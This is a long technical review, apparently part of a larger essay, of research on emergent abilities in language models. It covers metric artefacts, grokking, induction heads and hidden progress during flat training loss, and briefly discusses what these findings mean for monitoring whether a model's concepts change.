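*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that developers could predict a model's average loss much better than any specific ability, just as the weather is easier to predict for a season than for a single day. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 percent of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion weights got 8 percent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 percent. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30 percent (guessing gives 25), and the version with 280 billion scored 60 percent.

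*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of the paper's examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands what a word means in a given sentence. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the cause was its architecture or training objective. Google's PaLM later passed the test without any major change in architecture, but only at 540 billion weights.

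Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring rules partly explained the sudden jumps in ability. A test that demands an exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so it can hide gradual improvement. They saw this on six BIG-bench tasks, where the loss improved before accuracy did. But they thought scoring rules couldn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice with no intermediate steps to get wrong.

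### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a simple model. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of getting a token right is e raised to the power of minus the loss, so it rises smoothly too. If an answer has L tokens and errors on different tokens are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with a probability of about pᴸ. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which changes in proportion to p. For an answer of ten tokens, the same three models look very different under the two scores:

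| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Probability that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.107 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The last step raises p half as much as the step before it but raises exact-match accuracy more than four times as much.

The GPT-3 addition scores fit this picture reasonably well. If each sum had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of the published score. That gives at most 0.22 for the models below 6 billion weights, 0.43 at 13 billion and 0.93 at 175 billion. Accuracy per digit therefore rises by at least 0.64 per tenfold increase in size up to 13 billion weights, and by 0.44 from there to 175 billion. Its growth slows over the range where the published score rises most steeply.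 The calculation is rough, because many of the sums have four digits and carrying makes errors depend on each other.

Scores on multiple-choice tests can jump even though the answers are short. A question is usually graded 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

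Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on the four GPT-3 models that the public could query, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped. When they instead counted the edits needed to correct each answer, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. They then went back to exact match and wrote many more test questions. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1 percent has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so it will usually look unable to do the task. On the larger tests, every model beat chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as pᴸ implies. This is better evidence than the change of metric because the predicted pattern appears under the same metric that had seemed to show a jump. But they tested only four models,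 ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights, so nobody can tell how smooth the curve is between those sizes.

They also analysed published BIG-bench results, which cover 39 preferred metrics. At most five of these showed signs of emergence on an automatic measure, which divides the total rise in score by the typical step between neighbouring models. This measure depends heavily on the intermediate scores, so 4, 5, 6 and 85 percent get a value of 81, while 4, 10, 20 and 85 percent get only 8.1. In a list that Wei had annotated by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities. The significance of this share depends on how many BIG-bench results use those two metrics. For Google's LaMDA models, Schaeffer and colleagues could re-score the answers themselves, and the jumps they had found with the multiple-choice grade disappeared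 under the Brier score.

Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

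These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not that scoring rules produced every published jump. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper was more careful and explicitly did not claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

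Jason Wei answered the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, arguing that exact match is often the score people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and has little use for a model that answers 37. This is a good reason to keep measuring exact match, but it is not evidence of a sudden change inside the model, because a small change in probabilities can move the answer from 37 to 38.

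His other examples bear more directly on that question. On a BIG-bench task of transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself had a large kink. On some other tasks, several metrics that give partial credit all rose sharply at the same model size. Scores on a few tasks fell over several model sizes before rising sharply, which a smooth rise in p would not easily produce. Wei also rejected the idea that logarithmic axes create the jumps, since the addition curve still spikes on an ordinary axis. He accepted that testing enough intermediate model sizes would probably show a continuous curve. That curve would still be flat up to some size and then rise, and no one could tell from the flat part when the rise would begin.

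In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of mathematical word problems in each language), the models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

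Du and colleagues still found the threshold on the two exams when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer. The Brier score, where lower is better, is harder to interpret because it improved even before their models' loss fell to the threshold. With four options and squared errors summed over all of them, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25 percent gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the questions. Du and colleagues' models did not beat 0.75 until their loss crossed the threshold. Lower confidence could also explain some of the smoothness in the re-scored LaMDA results, since Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score too.

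Du and colleagues' result is strong evidence that some thresholds don't come from all-or-nothing scoring. But they found an elbow, where a flat line starts to slope, and the models improved gradually after it. They checked continuous scores only for the exams, not for the mathematical problems. On a multiple-choice exam, a model also has to learn to answer in the required format before its knowledge can raise its score, so the elbow may partly mark the point at which models could use knowledge they already had.

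### Competition for capacity

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) produced abrupt changes in memorization. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A model can get such facts right only by memorizing them. When the share of biographies was fixed, small models memorized almost none, but above a certain size accuracy quickly rose past 60 percent.

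The same thing happened when they fixed the model size and varied the share of biographies in the training text. Models with 70 million weights recalled 0.8 percent of the facts when biographies made up 25 percent of the text, 7.3 percent when they made up 30 percent, and 58.1 percent when they made up 45 percent. Extra training did not remove the threshold. At a 20 percent share, a model trained on each biography about 3,000 times still recalled almost nothing. The transitions also appeared in the validation loss, a continuous score, so they did not depend on exact-match scoring.

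Gu and colleagues explained the threshold as the result of a trade-off. A model with capacity M does best if it spends each unit of capacity where that unit reduces the loss most. Suppose the loss on web text is C + A/Mᵅ. An extra unit of capacity then reduces it by αA/Mᵅ⁺¹, which shrinks as the model grows. A unit spent on biographies saves a constant amount p, the frequency of each fact within the biographies (not the probability p of the previous sections). If biographies make up a share r of the training text, they become worth learning when

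rp > (1 − r)αA/Mᵅ⁺¹.

The ideal model stores none of the biographies below that size, and above it all additional capacity goes to storing them until the model has them all. At the threshold, extra capacity lowers the loss equally whether it goes to the biographies or to the rest of the data, so the loss on the whole mixture has no kink there. In this idealized case, a model's knowledge of one subject goes from none to complete while the overall scaling curve stays smooth.

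The threshold is also predictable. The theory predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of the model's size, with an exponent of about 1.28 for this web text, and the measured exponent was 1.15. Gu and colleagues saw similar thresholds for a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line. They expect the transitions to be less visible in real collections of text, where facts differ in frequency and difficulty and so have different thresholds. The experiments show that a specific ability can appear abruptly as models grow, even under a continuous score, but that ability is mostly storage, and a model doesn't need new concepts to memorize more birthdays.

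### Hundreds of runs at each size

A typical scaling plot shows one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks at each size to add numbers. The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

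Networks below a minimum size (three layers in one series) never succeeded on the longer numbers. Above it, most runs either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but the most common result switched from failure to success at a size well above the minimum. Suppose 30 percent of runs succeed at one size and 70 percent at the next. A researcher who trains one network of each size has a 49 percent chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like an emergent ability. There is also a 21 percent chance that both succeed, a 21 percent chance that both fail, and a 9 percent chance that the ability seems to vanish in the larger network.

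To check whether exact match had caused the split, Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which varies continuously. The networks still fell into two groups. The jumps are real in the sense that a given network usually either has the ability or lacks it. But the size at which a single series of models jumps depends partly on chance, and the probability that a network has the ability changes smoothly with size, apart from the abrupt start at the minimum size.

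In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues also tested larger models without pretraining each one from scratch. They took Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion weights, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They did this 80 times for each of several mixtures of news and MMLU questions, and trained the model further each time. With 5 percent MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10 percent, some runs scored near zero and others scored 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing, or above. With more than 20 percent, every run did about as well as guessing or better. At the 10 percent mixture, the runs also fell into separate groups by MMLU loss, but their training losses formed a distribution with a single smooth peak. A developer who looked only at the training loss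 could not have told which runs had learned the format. These runs only approximate independent pretraining, since they shared most of their starting weights.

Another of their experiments comes closer to showing a difference in concepts. They trained networks to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The example questions fitted two rules, one based on the grammatical structure of the sentence and one based only on the order of the words. They then tested which rule each network had learned, using sentences on which the rules disagree. When the mixture of training data favoured the grammatical rule, networks with three layers mostly scored around 70 percent, as if they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100 percent and some scored zero. Two networks of the same size, trained on the same kind of data, could therefore learn different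 rules. The experiment compares networks only at the end of training, so it does not show a network switching from one rule to the other.

### Equal loss, different ability

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, tracked Llama 2, a model trained almost entirely on English, as they continued its training on Basque. One version trained only on Basque text, and the other on a mix that was 20 percent English. For the models with 13 billion weights, the final perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on Basque text was 2.79 without English and 2.82 with it, a difference in loss of about 0.01 nats. But on Basque exams, the model trained without English scored 35.2 percent and the other scored 42.5 percent.

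In the version with 7 billion weights, the two runs had almost the same perplexity curves. But between steps 2,000 and 4,000 of 10,000, the run with English suddenly gained 8 points on the exams, and the other run never made a similar gain. Elhady and colleagues traced this gap to the first few steps of training. They tested whether the models could pick up a simple pattern from a few examples, such as choosing the largest number in each list. Without English, this ability fell to almost zero in those steps and only partly recovered. The weights of the run without English also moved further in the first ten steps than the other run's did in all of training. Including English for only the first 10 percent of the steps avoided most of the damage.

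This is a problem for anyone who relies on a smooth loss curve or an accuracy curve to detect when something changed. The loss on Basque text did not show the damage, and the exam scores showed it only around step 3,000. The perplexity of the exam answers, a continuous score, showed it in time, rising sharply in the first few steps. The smooth-scaling reply can still hold if its defenders monitor a wide enough range of text, including text unlike the new training data. Du and colleagues' finding that equal loss means equal ability can also still hold, since they trained all their models on the same data. But developers often change the data between stages of training, which makes comparing losses much less informative. The experiment did not examine concepts directly, and a large change in the weights need not mean a large change in what the network represents.

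### Predicting a jump in advance

Even real jumps in ability would matter less for safety if developers could predict them from smaller models. Wei thought a smooth substitute score would be very valuable if it allowed such predictions, but had seen no substantial evidence that one did. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned models that still performed at chance level, training them a little further on examples of the task.

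They described performance as a flat line followed by a slope:

performance = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B,

where B is the chance level, A is the steepness of the improvement, and E is the loss at which it begins. Fine-tuning moved E to a higher loss, so weaker models could do the task, and more examples moved it further. Snell and colleagues fitted a curve to this shift, E = k(log D)ᵃ + c, where D is the number of examples and k, a and c are constants. They then extrapolated back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. On four standard tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one, and in some cases they needed only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared.

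A modest amount of fine-tuning can bring out an ability before it shows up in ordinary tests, which suggests that some parts of the ability are already present. This gives some support to the view that change is gradual beneath the jumps. But Snell and colleagues also found that the thresholds on MMLU and a common-sense test remained when they used a continuous score. Their method also requires developers to name the ability in advance and have examples of it, so it can help only with known dangers, such as writing malicious software.

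Splitting a test by difficulty can reveal progress that a flat average hides. Suppose accuracy on the easier half of the questions rises from 30 to 40 percent while accuracy on the harder half falls from 20 to 10 percent, perhaps because larger models fall for tempting wrong answers. The average stays at 25 percent, so a forecaster who sees only the average has no reason to expect a change. If accuracy on the harder half later recovers, the average will rise quickly. Fitting a separate curve to each half can give some warning, as long as each half keeps following its curve.

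### What the scores leave open

The metric critique shows that an all-or-nothing score can jump while the probability of each token improves steadily, and that this steady improvement is enough to explain the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic scores, one of the most prominent examples of emergence. Those jumps are therefore poor evidence for a sudden reorganization inside the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, and the experiments with continuous scores show why the debate continues.

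The critique does not establish that the inside of a model changes smoothly. Accuracy per token is an average over questions, and different internal changes can produce the same average. Suppose a model averages 0.8 on ten-digit answers. It may have an independent 0.8 chance of getting each digit right, in which case about 11 percent of its answers are fully correct. Or it may have a reliable method for 78 percent of the questions and guess the digits of the rest, in which case about 78 percent are fully correct. The average can rise smoothly from one model to the next in both cases, but in the second it rises because the reliable method covers more questions. Comparing accuracy per token with the share of fully correct answers can help to tell these cases apart, and the geometric fall in GPT-3's accuracy favours the first. Neither score shows what method the model uses, or whether a smaller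 model used the same one.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argued that researchers should not call an ability emergent until they have identified the internal mechanism behind it. In physics, a claim of emergence requires a new, simpler description that still predicts what the system will do. For example, engineers can describe a flowing liquid by its pressure and total mass without tracking each molecule. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that the network uses and that explain its behaviour without reference to individual weights. Because training adjusts every part of a network to fit a vast body of text, Krakauer and colleagues do not consider outward behaviour sufficient evidence that the network has reorganized itself.

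A jump in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. Describing a liquid as a fluid instead of as molecules requires new concepts, but the liquid itself need not change abruptly. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last loop, and then suddenly work. Krakauer and colleagues would not call that emergence, because the loop completes the existing design without reorganizing the program. A language model's score could jump for a similar reason while the model kept all its old concepts. The score could also rise smoothly while the model replaced them.

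## Experiments on small networks whose workings can be read

To find out whether a model has replaced its concepts, researchers need to know what method it uses at each checkpoint. Nobody knows this for most of what a large language model does. But researchers have worked out some small networks almost completely, so they can follow a mechanism through training and compare its growth with the loss curve. The mechanism formed quickly in some of these experiments, while in others it grew slowly and only the network's performance jumped.

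### Mechanisms that form quickly

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. Attention heads in these layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines a mechanism that completes repeated patterns.

The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a story has mentioned "the Dursleys", which the model reads as the tokens "Durs" and "leys", and now "Durs" appears again. The first head has already stored at each token a record of the token before it, so the earlier "leys" is marked as following "Durs". The second head, called the induction head, uses that record to find "leys" and raises its probability as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence.

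Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training. A model that makes good use of earlier text should predict the 500th token of a passage better than the 50th, so they used the difference between the two losses to measure in-context learning. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer, then stayed level. Induction heads formed during the same period. The loss fell more steeply for a while, leaving a small bump in the curve, which otherwise flattened steadily. For a large model, this period covers perhaps 1 or 2 percent of training.

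Olsson and colleagues took the bump as a sign of a widespread change, since many abilities that interest people, such as arithmetic, would be "microscopic on the loss curve". Even here, the average loss did not show everything that changed. The models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" in the text until then.

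Several tests suggest that induction heads caused the improvement. A one-layer model cannot form them, and its loss curve has no bump. Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that each head could mix in information about the previous token, which made the first of the two heads unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper ones acquired it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small trained models made only of attention layers eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker, because Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models and had only about 15 checkpoints for each. The underlying event may also be broader than the formation of induction heads. For example, models may first learn to combine their layers in this window, with induction heads as one result.

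*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar change in a transformer trained to pick the right label from examples in its context. The network first learned to guess between the two labels it could see, which gives a loss of about 0.69 nats. The loss then dropped suddenly to nearly zero as induction heads formed in the second layer. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had also helped lower the loss through their direct connection to the output. By the end, cutting that connection reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so the network seems to have replaced an early method with a better one.

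In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a masked language model, on ordinary text and found sudden internal change. BERT learns by guessing hidden words from the words on both sides. During training, some of its attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues measured how often the strongest links matched a standard grammatical analysis. This score rose abruptly at the start of a steep fall in the loss that lasted from about step 20,000 to step 30,000. Shortly afterwards, the model rapidly got better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Both jumps remained under continuous scores, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

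They then interfered with the process by adding a term to the training loss that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. These were the results after 100,000 steps:

| Training | Loss on hidden words | Accuracy on grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Links rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Links penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Links penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

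Without the grammatical links, the model improved in some other way, with a separate sharp drop in loss at around step 6,000. If Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty well before then, the links formed even earlier and more strongly than usual, although the advantage faded with longer training. If they kept the penalty on much longer, the abrupt rise in grammatical links never came. The worst time to lift it was during the early drop, which left the model worse on every measure. A few thousand steps could therefore decide which of two methods a network learned. These results call for caution, because the strength of the links did not correlate with grammatical ability across ordinary runs with different random seeds, and the penalty may have affected more than grammar.

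The findings on induction heads and grammatical links support one part of the smooth-scaling reply, that a broad change inside a model will show up in its loss. But they count against the idea that these internal changes are always gradual.

### A new method behind a flat training loss

In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly and only much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed the inner workings of a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 is 7. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, going through them 40,000 times, and tested it on the rest.

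The network treats numbers as angles. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of their angles and combines them with school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

along with the matching formula for the sine. It then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 only for the right answer. One frequency is not enough, because with k = 14 an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

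Nanda and colleagues checked this account by editing the network. When they kept only the key frequencies in its output scores, the loss fell by 70 percent. When they instead removed the internal directions that carry those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

Once they knew the network's final method, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They calculated a "restricted loss" using only the key frequencies in the output, which measures how well that method works by itself. They also calculated an "excluded loss" with those frequencies removed, which measures how well the network could still answer its training questions without them.

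For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized answers and did not use the key frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the restricted loss fell and the excluded loss rose, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network increasingly relied on the new method for questions it had already memorized. The test loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network shed its memorized answers. The likely cause is weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so favours a method that needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or similar pressure, the networks never grokked.

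The middle stage is a real example of what the Alignment Research Center imagined with the Game of Life, since the network built its new method before removing the old one. The change also resembles a small change of ontology. A network that memorizes can treat the 113 numbers as unrelated labels, whereas the new method places them on circles, where each number has neighbours. (A later section covers how number representations develop in large-scale pretraining.) But the change took about 8,000 passes, so anyone who checked the right measure every few hundred passes would have had advance warning.

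Later work supports the picture of slow growth. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a transformer that learned division modulo 97. It fitted its training data in fewer than 1,000 steps but answered new questions correctly only after about 79,000. Regular patterns formed gradually in its activations while its accuracy on new questions stayed near zero. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) found that a general measure of the quality of a network's representations improved throughout training, well before grokking. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a theory of how the trigonometric features emerge from random weights in two-layer networks.

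Grokking can also be reversed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes an explanation in which the memorizing and general methods compete and the more efficient one wins. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method loses it. Further training can therefore remove a concept that a network has learned.

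Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, showed that a network's accuracy on new examples can rise sharply while its training loss stays nearly flat and well above zero. This addresses an objection that a defender of smooth scaling could raise, that the training loss in the experiments above was already too close to zero to change much. They trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31 and, before starting the runs, chose a window from update 4,500 to update 12,000. In that window, each network's training loss varied by less than 8 percent and its training accuracy stayed at 100 percent, while its accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to more than 90 percent.

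Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a separate output layer to each network's internal features, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90 percent accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did, so the features could support accurate predictions well before the network's own output was accurate. In a one-layer transformer, the training loss rose while accuracy on new pairs approached 100 percent.

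The paper's training method makes this outcome easier to produce. It moves the weights by a fixed distance at every update, however weak the signal from the loss, so the weights keep moving when the loss is flat. The paper also proves that features can improve while the loss stays flat, but the proof covers only networks that start from specially constructed weights.

### Flat loss on fresh data

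Grokking depends on repeated training on a small set of examples. Pretraining uses most text only once or a few times, so a language model's training loss is a much better guide to how it handles new text. When Nanda and colleagues trained their networks on enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply after a delay, so memorization cannot fully explain the suddenness.

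Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on a task called sparse parity, with new examples at every step so that memorizing them would not help. Each example was a random string of n values, each +1 or −1. The right answer was the product of k of those values, and the network had to learn which ones. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possibilities. Finding only some of the positions does not improve accuracy. A network that has found two of the three still gets half the answers wrong, because the third value flips the sign at random.

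Many kinds of network learned the task, usually after a long period in which neither loss nor error improved noticeably. They do not seem to have found the right positions by random search. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but none of a million runs did, and the time to success depended mostly on a network's starting weights and much less on which examples it was trained on. Barak and colleagues showed that the training signal is slightly stronger for the relevant positions than for the others, and that the effect builds up over many steps. During the flat period, the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value kept growing.

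They could solve a simplified network exactly. It divides the inputs into k groups with one relevant position in each, takes a weighted sum of every group, and multiplies the sums. If k = 3 and all the weights start at 1, the weight w on each relevant position obeys

dw/dt = w²,

and the other weights do not change. The solution is w = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. Suppose each group has 10,000 inputs. The irrelevant ones add up to a random number with a typical size of 100, which drowns out the relevant one until w is fairly large. The error therefore stays above 49 percent, barely better than guessing, until about t = 0.97. The weights never jump, but nearly all the visible improvement comes in the last 3 percent of the time. Barak and colleagues proved that the flat period takes up an ever larger share of training as the groups grow.

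The flat period also depends on the network's design. In some wide networks with a different type of neuron, the error fell steadily from the start. Researchers have since proved that hidden progress occurs in other settings, and Kumar and Sankaranarayanan cite several examples in which one network learns to imitate another.

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for hidden progress in features that people can interpret. They trained more than 18,000 transformers on ten tasks, including binary arithmetic and finding routes through graphs, and no network saw an example twice. On six tasks, the best achievable loss stayed flat or fell slowly as compute increased, then dropped quickly. Similar drops occurred within single training runs.

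Naidu and colleagues used probes to search for the intermediate values that a textbook algorithm would compute, such as the carry in addition or the queue of points still to visit in breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting point. The probes could read several of these values before the loss dropped, and they called these "quiet features". Other features appeared only during or after the drop. In the task of finding the run of numbers with the largest sum, for example, the networks learned early to represent whether the previous number was negative, but learned to represent the best running total only later.

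Binary addition shows why a feature can be useless at first. Each digit of the answer depends on two input digits and a carry, and is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. This is the parity problem again, with k = 3. A network that computes the carry but has not learned to combine it with both input digits does no better than chance, and its loss on that digit stays at 0.69 nats.

To test whether the networks used the quiet features, Naidu and colleagues erased them. If a probe reads a feature from the activations x by computing w·x + b, they replaced x with

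x − ((w·x + b)/‖w‖²)w,

the nearest point at which the probe is completely undecided. They then compared the damage with the effect of erasing a random direction:

| Task | Erased feature | Extra change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 digits | carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 digits | carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 digits | carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 digits | next digit of the first number | 0.0 |
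| Addition, 32 digits | next digit of the first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 digits | next digit of the first number | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 digits | carry | −20.3 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | queue | −43.6 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |

These numbers come from networks that had already learned their tasks. In the extended version of the paper, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that the losses for addition were below a billionth of a nat before they erased anything. So the finished networks rely on most of these features, and the probes show that such features exist before the loss falls. Neither result shows that the features affected the networks' answers during the flat period.

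For many quiet features, the probes did worse on the networks with the most training than on those that had just begun to improve. Naidu and colleagues fitted new probes to each network, so the probes should still have found the information if it had only moved to a different direction. They suggested that the most-trained networks may have switched to other representations, but they did not test this, and the networks they compared came from separate runs. The switch would have to be partial, since the probes still did better than chance. If the switch is real, it is close to what worries people about ontological crises, because a concept the network learned early would be fading just as its performance became perfect.

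The best evidence that hidden progress controls when the loss falls comes from Gopalani and Hu's *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025). They trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The first output was just a copy of the first number, which the network learned early, but its other outputs became repetitive. After about 50 steps, roughly 80 percent of the outputs matched the output that followed. By then, the network's internal representations of different positions had become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means that they point in the same direction). Gopalani and Hu called this "representation collapse". It was absent at the start, so training had caused it.

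Meanwhile, the share of attention on the correct inputs grew gradually, rising noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely fell. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct inputs by 10 from the first step, the network learned faster and the similarity peaked at only about 0.6. When they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2, the flat period lasted longer. The flat period disappeared when they gave a new network the finished attention mechanism and trained only the later layers. Giving it other finished parts did not help.

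Gopalani and Hu also found representation collapse in real language models. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the average similarity between internal representations rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps of training. In OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Internal representations can therefore change drastically within a few hundred steps, at least at the start of training, when a model has learned few concepts. They did not test whether language models also make hidden progress toward later abilities.

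### Gradual growth that the loss does not show

The smooth-scaling reply claims both that an AI's world model changes gradually and that loss curves and benchmark trends show the change. These experiments support the first claim, since the mechanism behind an abrupt change in behaviour had often been growing for most of the flat period before it. They give less support to the second, because performance stayed flat during that growth. The optimistic view that developers can keep an AI honest through small corrections depends on gradual change.

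The same growth counts against the idea that such changes are visible in the loss, because it left almost no trace there. Someone who watched only the training loss of Nanda and colleagues' network would have concluded that nothing happened for 8,000 passes, while training was replacing the network's method. So a developer cannot treat a flat or smooth loss as evidence that a model's concepts are staying the same, even if those concepts never change suddenly.

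Defenders of the reply can answer that these tasks are unusual. Half of a parity or addition mechanism does not lower the loss, whereas half of a concept is often useful for predicting ordinary text. For example, a model can lower its loss by learning only that the next word is probably a city. Induction heads and grammatical links both changed the prediction of many tokens, and both had a visible effect on the loss. But a language model's average loss could hide a flat period on any single skill. Naidu and colleagues leave open whether quiet features occur in natural language.

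Each network also had only one task and one correct method to find, so its new concepts were simply better than its old ones. None of the experiments included a goal that referred to the old concepts, so none could show what would happen to such a goal when the concepts changed.

Hidden progress is hard to monitor mainly because researchers usually know what to measure only after the mechanism has formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that they typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues needed the five key frequencies before they could calculate the restricted loss. Even then, they could not predict when the jump would come, and they described their measures as specific to small networks on one task.

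Small changes to the task or the training can make a measure of a network's inner workings useless. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that a measure of how few frequencies a network uses tracks grokking well for modular addition, but that multiplication needs a different measure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that networks trained with different settings can learn different mechanisms even for addition. A developer watching for one mechanism could miss another that gives the same answers.

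More general measures avoid some of this. *Two Speeds of Learning* used one that does not refer to any particular algorithm, and *ILDR* (2026) proposes detecting grokking early from the geometry of a network's representations. Developers might learn from such measures that something is changing, but not which concept is changing or whether a goal depends on it. POLCA takes another approach, splitting a smooth loss curve into parts to look for hidden changes.

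## Splitting a smooth loss curve into its parts

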